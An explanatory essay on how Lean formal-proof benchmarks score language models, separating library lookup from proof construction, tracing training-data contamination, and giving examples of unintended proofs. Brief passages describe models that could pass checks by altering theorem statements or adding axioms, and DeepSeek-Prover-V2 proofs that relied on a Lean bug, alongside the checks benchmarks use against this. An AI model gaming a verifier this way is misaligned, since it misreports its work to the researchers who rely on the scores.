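# Do language models' formal proofs show reasoning or recall of the library?

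## How Lean benchmarks score a proof

Lean is a programming language and proof assistant in which people write mathematical statements and proofs that a computer checks. Researchers also use it to test language models. They collect theorems without proofs into a benchmark and ask a model to prove each one. Lean accepts or rejects each proof, so no human has to grade it. People who work in Lean usually import Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and proved theorems, and cite what they need. A language model can do the same, and it has usually seen Mathlib in training. An accepted proof may therefore be an argument the model put together or a citation of a theorem that already contains the answer, and the benchmark awards one point in either case.

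### Statements, tactics and the kernel

Rothgang, in *Growing mathlib*, a set of seminar slides, gives the routine of a Lean user: import a library, write a statement in the Lean language, write a proof with the help of tactics, and have Lean check it. In a benchmark the authors supply the import and the statement, and the model supplies the proof. A small example is the claim that there are arbitrarily large prime numbers:

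```
import Mathlib

theorem large_primes (n : ℕ) : ∃ p, n ≤ p ∧ Nat.Prime p := by
  sorry
```

The line that begins with `theorem` is the formal statement. It introduces a natural number n, and the part after the second colon is the claim that some p is at least as large as n and is prime. The word `sorry` is a placeholder for the missing proof. Lean compiles a file containing `sorry` but gives a warning, so an author can leave gaps while working. A benchmark's checks reject any final answer that still depends on `sorry`.

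The model replaces `sorry` with tactics, which are commands that change or close a goal. A goal is a statement that remains to be proved. For example, `induction` splits a claim about all natural numbers into a base case and a step from one number to the next, and `linarith` closes goals that follow from linear inequalities. After each edit, Lean returns any errors and remaining goals.

Mathlib already has the theorem in the example, so the single line `exact Nat.exists_infinite_primes n` proves it by citing it by name. A longer proof uses Euclid's argument, which takes the smallest prime factor p of n! + 1. If p were smaller than n, it would divide n!, and so it would also divide 1, which no prime does. This proof takes perhaps ten lines of Lean. It also cites the library, for instance for the fact that every number other than 1 has a prime factor, but none of the facts it cites already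 establishes that there are arbitrarily large primes.

When people doubt a proof that Lean has accepted, they seldom doubt its logic. Tactics can be elaborate programs, but nobody has to trust them, because they produce a fully explicit proof that the kernel then checks. The kernel is the small part of Lean that decides whether a proof establishes the exact formal statement. Independent checkers do the same job, and the Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"* runs them on a 112.1-million-line export of the entire library. Several accept all of it, the fastest in about a minute.

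### Mathlib and the tools that search it

Lean proofs ordinarily cite earlier results. The Lean community's undated *Mathlib statistics* page lists 107,386 definitions and 220,675 theorems by 588 contributors. Lean's website compares Mathlib to the standard libraries of software development and describes building formal proofs from scratch as impractical. The *Technical Report* on Mathlib's network structure counts 308,129 declarations (definitions, theorems and other named items) in a snapshot from February 2026, with 8.4 million dependency links among them, or about 27 per declaration.

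Benchmarks normally make all of Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library, available. *FATE* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2025), a series of algebra benchmarks, requires every problem file to depend only on Mathlib. *FormalProofBench* (Ravi, Ying and colleagues, 2026) deliberately includes some graduate-level problems whose solutions depend on a theorem that had only recently been added to Mathlib. This tests whether models can look the theorem up, as people who formalise mathematics constantly have to do. Finding that theorem is the expected way to solve these problems.

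Lean users have several ways to find a result whose name they don't know:

- `exact?` is a tactic that searches the imported library for a theorem that closes the current goal.
- Loogle is a search engine that finds Mathlib results by name or by the shape of their statements.
- `simp` is a tactic that simplifies the goal with library facts marked for that purpose, without the user having to name them.

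Newer engines, such as the one in *Lean Finder V2* (2026), search by meaning, so a user can describe the result instead of guessing its name.

The benefit of such tools is hard to isolate. In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) built a simple loop that keeps a model working on a proof until a checker accepts it or the budget runs out. Removing the search tools, the ability to run scratch code and Lean's language server (which reports goals and definitions) reduced the number of solved problems from 69 to 49 on a sample of 100 undergraduate competition problems, and from 63 to 49 on 100 advanced algebra problems. But restoring any single search tool, or scratch code alone, recovered most of the loss. The drop therefore measures the value of looking things up or testing them, whether through library search or other means.

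Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026) tests models on 100 private problems from qualifying exams and textbooks. Its logs show that some of the strongest models make few tool calls. They look for a particular lemma, confirm it in Lean and submit. A common failure is searching repeatedly for a theorem that does not exist. This pattern is compatible with library lookup, but also with ordinary proof writing, because a lemma found this way may be one small part of a long argument.

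### From an informal problem to a reported score

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) traces how a problem becomes part of a score. Someone picks an informal problem, such as an olympiad question or a textbook exercise, and a person or a program translates it into a formal Lean statement. The model receives that statement and returns a proof, which the kernel accepts or rejects. An evaluation program then counts the accepted proofs and reports a percentage. Only the kernel's check provides mathematical certainty. If the translation was wrong (a misformalisation), the check is just as rigorous, but the proof is of the wrong theorem.

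A file can also compile without proving the theorem the benchmark set, if the model altered the statement or added the desired conclusion as an axiom. Benchmarks therefore run automatic checks in addition to the kernel's. Moalla and colleagues use SafeVerify, which compares the submission with the original statement, allows only Lean's three standard axioms, and rechecks the new material with the kernel. Jiang and colleagues match the text of the submitted theorem and definitions against the originals. Ravi and colleagues reject any attempt that contains the word `axiom`.

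These rules vary. The tactic `native_decide` closes a goal by running compiled code, so anyone who accepts it must trust Lean's compiler as well as the kernel. SafeVerify rejects proofs that rely on it, while Vals AI accepts them after reversing an earlier decision. In Lean versions before 4.20.0, a bug let the search tactic `apply?` report success although no theorem had gone through the normal kernel check. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found at least three claimed proofs by the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 that depended on this bug, which Lean's developers have since fixed.

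If all of that is in order, acceptance certifies only that the proof establishes the statement. That certification is about as reliable as anything in mathematics, but it doesn't show how the model found the proof. The model may have remembered the name `Nat.exists_infinite_primes` from training, found it with Loogle, or hit on it after many wrong guesses. The kernel also has no information about the route the problem's author expected, so both proofs about large primes pass and get the same score.

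### Attempts and current scores

Many papers give a model several tries at each problem and report pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is accepted. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A prover that solves a certain problem once in a hundred tries has a 1% chance of credit at pass@1 and about a 47% chance at pass@64. Because the kernel discards failed attempts, a wrong guess, including one at the name of a library theorem, has no penalty beyond the computing time it uses.

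The oldest relevant benchmark, miniF2F, consists of 488 high-school competition problems. Researchers usually report results on a test set of 244, which can measure little further progress because recent systems solve nearly all of it. *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) reached 93.03% with 2,048 attempts per problem (pass@2048), while the best earlier open-source model needed 8,192 attempts to reach 92.2%. Chung, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Goedel-Architect*, then proved all 244, although for two of them they first supplied an informal proof written by another model.

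ProofNet takes its problems from university textbooks. *Diffusion-Proof* (2026) describes it as having 371 problems, with a test set of 186 that covers subjects such as analysis, linear algebra and topology. Scores here look much lower. Wizwand's *theorem proving* page of published results lists *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) at the top with 47.3% at pass@32, and *OProver* (2026) reports 33.2% with the same number of attempts. Both are openly released models trained for Lean. These figures probably understate what the best systems could do by late 2026, since general-purpose models now solve nearly everything on ProofBench, which draws on similar and often harder material. Four entrants had perfect ProofBench scores on October 29, 2026. In March the best model scored 33.5% on an earlier version, though the two versions are not strictly comparable.

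PutnamBench contains 672 problems from the Putnam, an undergraduate competition in the United States and Canada. When it appeared in July 2024, Tsoukalas (2024), one of its authors, reported that the methods tried on it had solved one of 640 Lean problems. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2026) had solved all 672 by August 25, 2026, and 28 of the statements were corrected along the way.

Results on PutnamBench also show that one "attempt" can involve much more than writing a single proof. In the main experiment by Chung and colleagues, an attempt means drafting a plan of lemmas and then revising it up to 16 times as parts fail. The initial plans solved 200 problems and the revisions brought the total to 508, which they report as pass@1. In work by Moalla and colleagues, some accepted single attempts ran for as long as 95 hours. A pass@1 score from such a system is no longer the share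 of problems a model gets right on its first try, so it can't be compared with the score of a model that writes one proof and stops.

FATE-X, the hardest part of the FATE series, has 100 algebra problems at the level of PhD qualifying exams or beyond. Thirty-eight of them needed new definitions for notions that Mathlib lacked at the time. Algebraists who had or were pursuing a doctorate solved 21% of the FATE-X problems they tried, working in ordinary language with two and a half hours for five problems. All eight models that Jiang and colleagues tested in 2025 scored zero, even with 64 attempts. By October 2026 the best result was 90 out of 100, from the *h1* loop with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

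Each of these totals counts accepted proofs that otherwise have little in common. Aleph's 672 proofs range from 7 lines to 7,598, and the cost per problem ranged from nine cents to $1,468.74. On ProofBench, the prover Aristotle wrote roughly 450 lines of supporting dimension theory to solve one exercise from Hartshorne's algebraic geometry textbook, and it received one point. Length alone does not show whether a prover looked up a result or constructed the argument. A seven-line proof may cite an existing theorem, but the problem may also be easy, or a strong tactic may finish it on its own.

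Suppose two provers each get the point for proving that there are arbitrarily large primes, one by citing `Nat.exists_infinite_primes` and the other by working through Euclid's argument. Someone who sees only the score can tell that both proved the theorem, but not how either did it.

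## What a model may have seen before the test

When a prover cites `Nat.exists_infinite_primes` without using a search tool, it has probably learned the name in training. Mathlib's files are public on GitHub, and virtually all modern language models train on public GitHub code, according to *miniCTX* (2024), a benchmark built from recent Lean projects. Those files contain names, statements, proofs and some solved competition problems. Each helps a model in a different way, and only some of that help makes a benchmark score misleading.

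### Four kinds of exposure

Before it attempts the large-primes problem, a model may have seen any of the following:

- The library's vocabulary and style, such as how contributors name theorems, which tactics they use and how they write hypotheses. A model needs this to write Lean that compiles, whatever the problem.
- The statement of a matching library theorem, here `Nat.exists_infinite_primes`, together with its name. A model that remembers both can finish the problem in one line without knowing why the theorem is true.
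- Mathlib's proof of that theorem, which uses Euclid's argument. A model that remembers the proof can write the argument out even under rules that forbid citing the theorem. It can also adapt the argument to related problems, such as showing that there are arbitrarily large primes of the form 4k + 3.
- The benchmark problem itself with a solution, for instance in a public collection of worked exercises. The model can then copy the answer.

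Adapting a known proof may take very little work. In one *miniCTX* example, a model's prompt included a proof that an open interval does not contain its left endpoint. The model proved the same fact about the right endpoint with nearly the same proof, changing `left` to `right` in the lemma names. Although this example does not show recall from training, a model could adapt a memorized proof in the same way.

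Researchers usually use "contamination" only when the model has seen the benchmark's own problems or solutions. A score should indicate how well a model would do on similar, untested problems. A memorised solution helps with only one problem, so it inflates that estimate. Knowledge of Mathlib also helps with other problems, and people who use the model to write Lean want it to have that knowledge.

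However, a matching library theorem can spoil a problem as a test of reasoning just as badly as a leaked solution can, because either one lets the model skip Euclid's argument. Even if a developer removed every benchmark problem from the training data, the model could still use the library theorem.

The distinction no longer holds when benchmark problems come from Mathlib. Some test sets consist of library theorems without their proofs, which the model has to supply. Mathlib's proofs are then the benchmark solutions, so ordinary training on GitHub contaminates the test. *miniCTX* concludes that this partially invalidates results on such benchmarks.

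Finding a theorem with a search tool during the test is different from having seen it beforehand. Some benchmarks supply search tools. A prover with Loogle or `exact?` can cite a lemma that someone added last week, and the tool returns the lemma's current name. In a closed-book test, which allows no search tools, a prover has only what it retained from an older copy of the library. In either case, the proof can amount to library lookup.

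### How a model remembers a lemma

During training, a language model repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text, and the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual continuation more likely. In a Mathlib file, a theorem's name comes just before its statement, and later proofs cite the name where they need that statement. To predict such text well, the model has to learn which names go with which statements and goals.

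Han, Rute and colleagues (2021), in *Proof Artifact Co-Training for Theorem Proving with Language Models*, trained a model on these links directly. They extracted examples from Mathlib's proofs in Lean 3, the previous version of the language. In about 2.5 million examples, the model predicts the next lemma from a goal, and in about 32,000 it predicts a theorem's name from its statement. Training on these and similar tasks alongside human-written proof steps raised the model's success rate on held-out Mathlib theorems from 32% to 48%.

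In one of its proofs, the model had to show that ‖g‖ ≤ 0 exactly when g = 0, where ‖g‖ is the norm, or size, of g. It cited the lemma `norm_eq_zero` with an `@` in front, which requires the writer to supply arguments that Lean normally infers. The text `@norm_eq_zero` never appeared in the training data, yet the model supplied the right number of arguments, each of the right type. It had therefore learned something about the form of the lemma and was not just repeating a line.

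In the same proof, recalling the lemma `norm_eq_zero` left little to prove, because it states that a norm is zero exactly when the element is zero, and norms are never negative. In another case, the model proved that tan x = sin x / cos x for real x using a list of simplification lemmas that included the same identity for complex numbers. The earlier human proof had split the problem into cases. Han and colleagues fairly present both proofs as evidence that the model has learned the library and can pick the right results from it, but the proofs are much weaker evidence that it can build an argument when the library has nothing so close.

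Some of this knowledge may come from outside Lean. The model did better when it was first trained on general mathematical writing. Han and colleagues suspect that Lean's theorem names partly explain this, since a name like `affine.simplex.dist_circumcenter_eq_circumradius` is a string of abbreviated mathematical phrases.

Giving a lemma's correct name doesn't prove that a model saw the lemma in training, because Mathlib's names follow conventions and a model can work out a name it has never seen. Han and colleagues tested this on about 2,800 theorems that contributors had added after the training data was complete. Given only the statement, the model got the exact name on its first guess for 20.1% of the theorems and within its first sixteen guesses for 30.0%.

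The wrong guesses were often close. For one theorem the model proposed `zsqrtd.lift_symm_apply`, while the actual name was `zsqrtd.lift_symm_apply_coe`. For a theorem about `ordnode`, a concept missing from the training data, every guess began with `ordinal`, a different concept with a similar name. A human reader might work out which theorem a close guess refers to, but Lean requires the exact name of something that exists.

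Mathlib's contributors also rename theorems. One of the model's correct guesses in 2021 was `finset.product_eq_bUnion`, which the library now calls `Finset.product_eq_biUnion`. A model that learned only the old name would fail to cite the theorem today, even if it had learned the statement correctly. Lean gives the same kind of error, an unknown identifier, when a model invents a lemma. So a failed citation may mean that the model learned an outdated name, got the name slightly wrong, or invented a lemma it needed.

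### A closed-book test of recall and proof skill

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *MathlibLemma*, tested how far models get without search tools on folklore lemmas, small facts that mathematicians use without comment and that Mathlib may lack. They gave GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, 109 Mathlib files and had it propose missing lemmas, discard those it judged false, and repair the rest until Lean accepted the statements. They then dropped 289 that the automatic tactic `aesop` proved at once, which left 4,028 statements without proofs.

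Each model received a statement and the imports and definitions needed to read it. It wrote a proof and could revise it twice after seeing Lean's error messages. The best single model proved about 19% of the statements, and all seven model configurations together proved about 37%, or 1,506. Liu and colleagues also split the results by subject:

| Model | Foundational | Applied | Abstract | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
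| GPT-5.1, low reasoning effort | 22.44% | 15.28% | 18.61% | 19.39% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 27.42% | 11.24% | 8.24% | 17.70% |
| GPT-5.1, no reasoning | 18.91% | 12.03% | 14.17% | 15.69% |
| All seven together | 47.48% | 27.48% | 30.93% | 37.39% |

The foundational group includes real analysis, sets and matrices, while the abstract group includes category theory and algebraic topology. Goedel-Prover-V2, an openly released model trained on Mathlib, led on foundational lemmas and fell far behind on abstract ones. GPT-5.1 often called lemmas that do not exist. Goedel-Prover-V2 rarely did, but it failed to construct the longer arguments that abstract problems need.

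To prove one of these lemmas, a model has to find an argument and remember enough of Mathlib to write it in Lean. Suppose for simplicity that these two abilities are independent. A model that finds the argument 95% of the time but remembers the necessary names only 20% of the time will prove 19% of the lemmas, and so will a model with those percentages swapped. The two models get the same score even though they have different weaknesses. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their closed-book rule "conflates reasoning with recall", and they regard the scores as a lower bound on what the models could do with better access to the library.

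To check whether the unsolved statements were provable, human experts attempted 138 that no model had proved. They proved 107 (78%), so false statements don't explain most of the models' failures in this sample. But the experts had mathematical skill and could use AI assistance as well as search Mathlib, so their success doesn't show how many of the lemmas the models would have proved with a search tool alone.

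The lemmas were supposed to be missing from Mathlib, so most should have no matching theorem there, and the models would have needed recall mainly for the ingredients of a proof. However, the check for novelty was light, and Liu and colleagues accept that some lemmas may restate existing theorems. They submitted six to Mathlib, whose maintainers merged three and rejected one as redundant. Six is too few to estimate how common such duplicates are. The percentages also don't show how well the best systems of late 2026 would do, because the models date from 2025 and the researchers ran GPT-5.1 only at its two cheapest settings.

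In *MathAdv*, Yuan, Sehwag and colleagues (2026) try to separate knowledge from proof writing by testing each. For 293 of their 321 university-level problems, they added a multiple-choice question about which theorem or idea would be most useful. One problem concerns the expected time for a random walk to reach either of two boundaries, and its options include the optional stopping theorem, a standard tool for such questions. They report that models often identify a useful approach but fail to turn it into a valid Lean proof. This only partly locates the failure, because a model may know the optional stopping theorem from textbooks without knowing its name in Mathlib. A correct choice therefore does not rule out a failure of recall.

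### Checking training data for test problems

Han and colleagues tested their model on 3,071 Mathlib theorems, so contamination was a direct risk. They kept the proofs of these theorems out of the Lean training data, but the model had first been trained on a large amount of general text, which might have included copies of Mathlib.

They identified three crawled collections as risks. CommonCrawl and WebText2 are large collections of web pages. The third was Python code from GitHub, which could include Lean files if the Python filter had a bug. They searched all three, along with mathematical papers and a question-and-answer site, for the names of the test theorems, using the string `div_eq_sub_div` for `nat.div_eq_sub_div`, for example.

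The search found 595 of the names. Many of the occurrences were harmless, but some were in Lean files, sometimes with the proof. Another 160 names had no underscore and would probably turn up in ordinary text, so the researchers did not check them. When they removed all 755 theorems and recalculated the results, the best model's pass rate fell from 48.4% to 47.4%.

This count was cautious because it excluded theorems whose names had appeared in innocent contexts. It could still miss a copy of a proof under a different name, and it covered only general text. Han and colleagues had divided Mathlib at random, so proofs in the training set could cite theorems from the test set, and the model may have legitimately learned those theorems' names and uses. The small adjustment suggests that leaked proofs did not explain the 2021 result, but it is weak evidence about current models, which are trained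 on far more code.

Developers of recent provers usually try to remove benchmark problems before training. *daVinci-Prover* (2026) describes a filter that strips the proof, comments and theorem name from each Lean example and checks whether the rest exactly matches a benchmark statement. It found 2 of ProofNet's 186 test problems in the training corpus, and the developers removed them. To avoid false matches, the filter automatically confirms a match only if the statement has at least 20 tokens (the small units a program divides text into) and 80 characters. It automatically confirms a shorter match only if the original text is identical or a link shows where it came from. The large-primes statement is shorter than these limits, so a copy under another theorem name could remain in the training data.

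The filter for *Pythagoras-Prover* goes further, flagging Lean examples that share any run of five tokens with a benchmark problem and removing those that Lean interprets as the same theorem despite different wording. It also strips names and constants from proofs and compares the remaining sequences of tactics. These checks can catch a disguised copy, but they don't test whether a theorem in the training data implies a benchmark problem. A more general library theorem can therefore pass through the filter and still provide a one-line proof.

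A benchmark problem can also reach the model through the prompt. In *Improving Autoformalization using Type Checking*, Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues (2024) studied the translation of informal statements into Lean, with ProofNet as one of their tests. They used a published few-shot prompt from ProofNet's creators, consisting of twelve worked examples that the model reads before the question. Four of the twelve were ProofNet problems, two from the validation set and two from the test set.

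Poiroux and colleagues identify the validation pair as exercise 13.1 in Munkres's topology textbook and exercise 1.1.34 in Dummit and Foote's algebra textbook, and both are in the prompt they reprint. They do not name the test pair. Three other examples in the prompt are exercises from Rudin's analysis textbook, which ProofNet also uses, so the test pair is probably among them. Two problems are 1.08% of the 186 in the test set, which agrees with their estimate that the overlap could affect results by at most about 1.1%. They excluded the overlapping problems from their own results.

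The overlap revealed answers in that experiment because the task was to write the Lean statement. The prompt contained no proofs, so the overlap would have helped much less if a model had to prove the same statements. The overlap also isn't evidence about training, since the models read the examples during the test.

### Published solutions to miniF2F

The overlap is much larger for miniF2F, a set of high-school competition problems. *MiniF2F* (2021) describes the proofs as "optionally attached" to the statements and does not treat them as secret. *miniCTX* reports that by 2024 the benchmark's own repository had full solutions to 72 of the 244 test problems. These were in Lean 3 but were easy to translate into the current version.

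*miniCTX* found solutions to another 12 test problems, all from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), in Mathlib's Archive and in Compfiles, a public catalogue of Lean proofs of competition problems. This brings the total to at least 84 of 244 (34%), including 12 of the 19 IMO problems in the test set.

The Archive is a folder of finished formalisations that sits beside the main library in the same repository. *FIMO* (2023), a benchmark of olympiad problems, already counted 32 IMO problems with solutions in the Mathlib project. Two that also appear in miniF2F are the first problem of the 1959 IMO, which is to prove that the fraction (21n + 4)/(14n + 3) is in lowest terms for every natural number n, and the first problem of 2019, which is to find all functions f from the integers to the integers with f(2a) + 2f(b) = f(f(a + b)).

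The line `import Mathlib` does not load the Archive, so a prover cannot cite these solutions during a normal test. They help only a model that saw them in training and can reproduce or adapt them. But a developer who trains on the whole Mathlib repository, perhaps just to teach a model the library's vocabulary, which is acceptable, will also contaminate the training data with these solutions unless they filter them out.

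Goedel-Architect proved all 244 test problems in 2026, but Lean solutions to about a third of them had been online for at least two years. Its perfect score is therefore a poor estimate of how it would do on new problems of the same difficulty, though their availability doesn't show that it copied any of the solutions.

### Whether to publish benchmark proofs

To avoid this, PutnamBench's creators ask everyone who uses the benchmark not to publish formal proofs of its problems. Kimina Prover's developers, who released their model openly, complied in 2025 by withholding its proofs of the ten problems it had solved.

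Yousefzadeh and Cao (2025), in *Advocate for Complete Benchmarks for Formal Reasoning*, object that this secrecy slows research. To find out which ten problems Kimina Prover solved, someone has to run it on the entire benchmark, which then had 657 theorems, with 192 attempts at each. They estimate that this would take a few graphics processors a couple of weeks. The secrecy also leads researchers to repeat one another's work when they write proofs by hand, and it delays the discovery of mistakes in the benchmark. Trying to prove a formal statement is the surest way to discover that it is false, and people were still finding errors in miniF2F in April 2025, four years after its release. Yousefzadeh and Cao want benchmark authors to publish complete proofs and model developers to publish their training data, so that anyone can check for overlap between the two.

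The case for keeping proofs secret is that nobody can reliably keep a proof out of training data once it is public. One reply is that a model that has seen a proof may still be unable to reproduce it. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 had trained on miniF2F's validation problems, yet it proved only 64% of them when given 32 attempts at each. The best provers also could not prove most of miniF2F's IMO problems, even after Lean proofs of them were released.

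Neither example is conclusive, because DeepSeek's developers did not disclose how many validation proofs the model had seen, and some of the provers that failed on the IMO problems may have finished training before the proofs came out. Contamination can also inflate a score without making it perfect, since a model that reproduces even a tenth of the leaked proofs gains points it would not gain on new problems.

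Secrecy has a limited effect because it covers only the Lean proofs. In *Lean benchmarks for modern (opaque) LLMs*, a discussion on the Lean community's chat forum (Rute and Poiroux, 2024), Rute, who also worked on the 2021 audit, pointed out that unless a problem is new, a proof in English or another language is probably online and in the training data. The model's task is then to translate a known proof into Lean. This applies to the Putnam competition, whose solutions have been public for decades. Rute also expected volunteers who formalise old competitions to publish more and more of PutnamBench's problems, whatever its creators ask. His suggested remedies include problems that stay completely hidden and new problems that count as a fair test only for a short time.

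Withholding the Lean files also prevents outsiders from checking whether a prover solved a Putnam problem by citing a matching library theorem.

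## Library lookup, proof construction and unintended proofs

A reader can see which library theorems a Lean proof cites. To classify the proof, the reader also has to judge how much of the problem those theorems already settle and whether the proof includes the step the problem was meant to test.

Library lookup means solving a problem mainly by finding and applying a library theorem that states the problem or implies it in a step or two. The prover may remember the theorem or find it with a search tool. Proof construction means building the main argument from weaker results, none of which already resolves the problem's central difficulty. Almost every Lean proof cites Mathlib, so a citation alone does not make a proof a lookup.

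An unintended proof is an accepted proof of the stated theorem that avoids the step the problem was meant to test. Whether a library lookup counts as unintended depends on the problem's purpose, and in some FormalProofBench problems a lookup is what the author wanted.

A constructed proof can also be unintended. ProofNet#, a corrected Lean 4 version of the textbook benchmark ProofNet, includes an exercise to show that 8 divides n² − 1 whenever n is odd. A student might write n = 2k + 1, which gives n² − 1 = 4k(k + 1), and notice that either k or k + 1 must be even. A prover can instead square the possible odd remainders, 1, 3, 5 and 7, and check that each square leaves remainder 1 on division by 8. This proof involves no library lookup, but it is unintended if the exercise was meant to teach the factorisation.

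### Three proofs that there are arbitrarily large primes

For the large-primes problem, the lookup proof is a single citation:

```
theorem large_primes (n : ℕ) : ∃ p, n ≤ p ∧ Nat.Prime p :=
  Nat.exists_infinite_primes n
```

Mathlib's documentation page *Infinitude of the primes*, built after July 2026, still lists the theorem under this name, although contributors renamed a companion theorem that month.

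Euclid's argument takes more lines:

```
theorem large_primes (n : ℕ) : ∃ p, n ≤ p ∧ Nat.Prime p := by
  have hne : n.factorial + 1 ≠ 1 := by
    have := Nat.factorial_pos n
    omega
  have hp : Nat.Prime (Nat.minFac (n.factorial + 1)) :=
    Nat.minFac_prime hne
  refine ⟨Nat.minFac (n.factorial + 1), ?_, hp⟩
  by_contra hlt
  have hd : Nat.minFac (n.factorial + 1) ∣ n.factorial :=
    Nat.dvd_factorial hp.pos (by omega)
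  have h1 : Nat.minFac (n.factorial + 1) ∣ 1 :=
    (Nat.dvd_add_right hd).mp (Nat.minFac_dvd _)
  exact hp.not_dvd_one h1
```

`Nat.minFac` gives the smallest prime factor of a number other than 1. The steps `hne` and `hp` show that `Nat.minFac` of n! + 1 is prime, and the lines from `by_contra` on derive the contradiction. None of the cited facts contains the idea of using n! + 1.

A model that remembers the library's proof can produce much the same file. The proof in Mathlib's source code begins with `let p := minFac (n ! + 1)`, and the model only has to change the theorem's name and add the prefix `Nat.` where the new file needs it. This is neither lookup nor construction, because the finished file doesn't apply a matching theorem and the model didn't build the argument.

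Two people who write Euclid's argument independently will also produce similar files. ZIB (2024), a research institute in Berlin, formalized the argument in Lean. Its version starts from a finite set of primes and shows that their product plus one has a prime factor outside the set. This takes an extra step that Mathlib's proof doesn't need, showing that the product is not zero, and it cites different lemmas. ZIB describes Mathlib's proof as more compact but effectively the same.

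So the length of a proof doesn't show whether a model recalled it or constructed it. The search tactic `exact?` could supply the one-line proof to a model that had never seen the theorem. A short proof can also contain the whole intended argument. Another ProofNet# exercise is to show that a group is abelian (meaning ab = ba for all elements a and b) if every element x satisfies x² = 1. Every element is then its own inverse, so ab = (ab)⁻¹ = b⁻¹a⁻¹ = ba. In Lean this takes a few lines, and the only substantial outside fact it uses is the rule for inverting a product.

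### Primes that leave remainder 3 on division by 4

A harder exercise is to prove that infinitely many primes leave remainder 3 when divided by 4, as 3, 7, 11 and 19 do. Sun (2020) asked how to state this in *How to write about there are infinite primes p % 4 = 3*, a thread on the Lean community's forum. One way to state it is that for every n there is a prime p ≥ n with `p % 4 = 3`.

Euclid's number is no longer enough. For n = 4 it is 4! + 1 = 25, and the only prime factor of 25 is 5, which leaves remainder 1. The usual solution takes N = 4·n! − 1 instead:

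1. N leaves remainder 3 on division by 4. It is odd, so each of its prime factors leaves remainder 1 or 3.
2. A product of numbers that all leave remainder 1 also leaves remainder 1. At least one prime factor p of N must therefore leave remainder 3.
3. If p were at most n, it would divide n!, and so it would also divide 1. Hence p is larger than n.

The exercise exists to teach the choice of N and the observation about products.

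A prover can now avoid both by using Mathlib's version of Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions. The theorem states that if a and q have no common factor greater than 1, infinitely many primes leave the same remainder as a when divided by q. The exercise is the case a = 3 and q = 4. To apply the theorem, the prover only has to show that 3 has a multiplicative inverse modulo 4. The number 3 is its own inverse, because 3 × 3 = 9 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4.

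Dirichlet's theorem is much harder to prove than the exercise. The argument with N works because an odd prime has only two possible remainders modulo 4. It fails modulo 5, where 27 leaves remainder 2 but its only prime factor, 3, leaves remainder 3. Dirichlet instead adapted an argument from analysis. In *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe how they formalised the theory of the Riemann zeta function and the L-functions of Dirichlet characters, along with a proof of Dirichlet's theorem. A prover that cites the theorem relies on this theory for an exercise that can be solved without it.

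ProofNet# contains a closely related problem from Ireland and Rosen's number theory textbook. The exercise is to show that infinitely many primes are congruent to −1 modulo 6, meaning they leave remainder 5 when divided by 6. The elementary proof uses 6·n! − 1. Dirichlet's theorem also proves this, apart from some translation between ways of writing remainders in Lean. The exercise is in chapter 3, and the book doesn't prove Dirichlet's theorem until chapter 16, so Ireland and Rosen did not expect students to cite it.

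When ProofNet appeared in February 2023, a prover could not cite Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progression from Mathlib. An undated early build of the library's documentation for the theorem lists the last two of the proof's four steps as work to be done. The finished theorem was in Mathlib by March 2025, when Loeffler and Stoll submitted their paper, so a prover could then cite it to solve the same exercise.

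In June 2025, Dirichlet's theorem was named `Nat.setOf_prime_and_eq_mod_infinite`. It may have a different name in newer versions of the library, because in July 2026 contributors replaced `setOf` with `setOfPred` in the name of another theorem about the set of all primes.

A prover that takes the shortcut gives a valid but unintended proof. Models also used Mathlib to avoid the crux of textbook exercises on a benchmark called TaoBench. The prover still has to choose the right theorem. Mathlib's *Primes congruent to one* has a similar-looking result, that for every positive k there are arbitrarily large primes that leave remainder 1 modulo k. Setting k = 4 gives primes such as 5 and 13, which don't help here.

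Without a large library, the elementary proof can be long. *Infinitely many primes three modulo four* builds it in a separate system of basic arithmetic, using 18 theorems and 467 lines of tactics. That system has no proof of Dirichlet's theorem, so the proof could not simply cite it. But the line count greatly exaggerates the difficulty of the central idea, because some of the lines deal with steps such as factorising a number, for which a Lean proof can cite Mathlib.

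### How close the library comes to the problem

The examples so far differ in how much the library leaves for the prover to do:

| What the library provides | Example | What remains for the prover |
|---|---|---|
| The target itself | −(−v) = v for a vector v | Cite the theorem |
| A theorem that implies it in a step or two | There is a prime strictly larger than n | Apply `Nat.exists_infinite_primes` to n + 1 |
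| A much stronger theorem that removes the difficulty | Infinitely many primes are congruent to −1 modulo 6 | Check that −1 and 6 have no common factor, and translate the result |
| Routine support only | Euclid's argument, without citing the theorem | Think of n! + 1 and derive the contradiction |

The vector identity is a ProofNet# exercise from Axler's linear algebra textbook. A student new to the subject is supposed to derive it from the vector space axioms, but Mathlib already has it as a general fact about negation. Mathlib also contains many small variants of theorems. For instance, its *Prime numbers* page restates `Nat.exists_infinite_primes` as the claim that the set of primes is infinite.

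The first three rows of the table are lookup, and only Euclid's argument is construction. But a citation that is a routine step in one proof can settle a different problem by itself. Euclid's argument uses `Nat.minFac_prime`, which states that for any natural number other than 1, the smallest factor greater than 1 is prime. If the exercise were to prove that every such number has a prime factor, citing this lemma would be lookup.

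Textbook authors can limit what students use in a proof by placing an exercise early in the book. In Herstein's algebra textbook, students have to show that a group with five elements is abelian before they learn Lagrange's theorem, which relates the size of a group to the sizes of its subgroups. They therefore have to work with the elements directly. A Lean prover has the whole library from the start, so it can finish in two steps by citing the facts that a group of prime order is cyclic and that cyclic groups are abelian.

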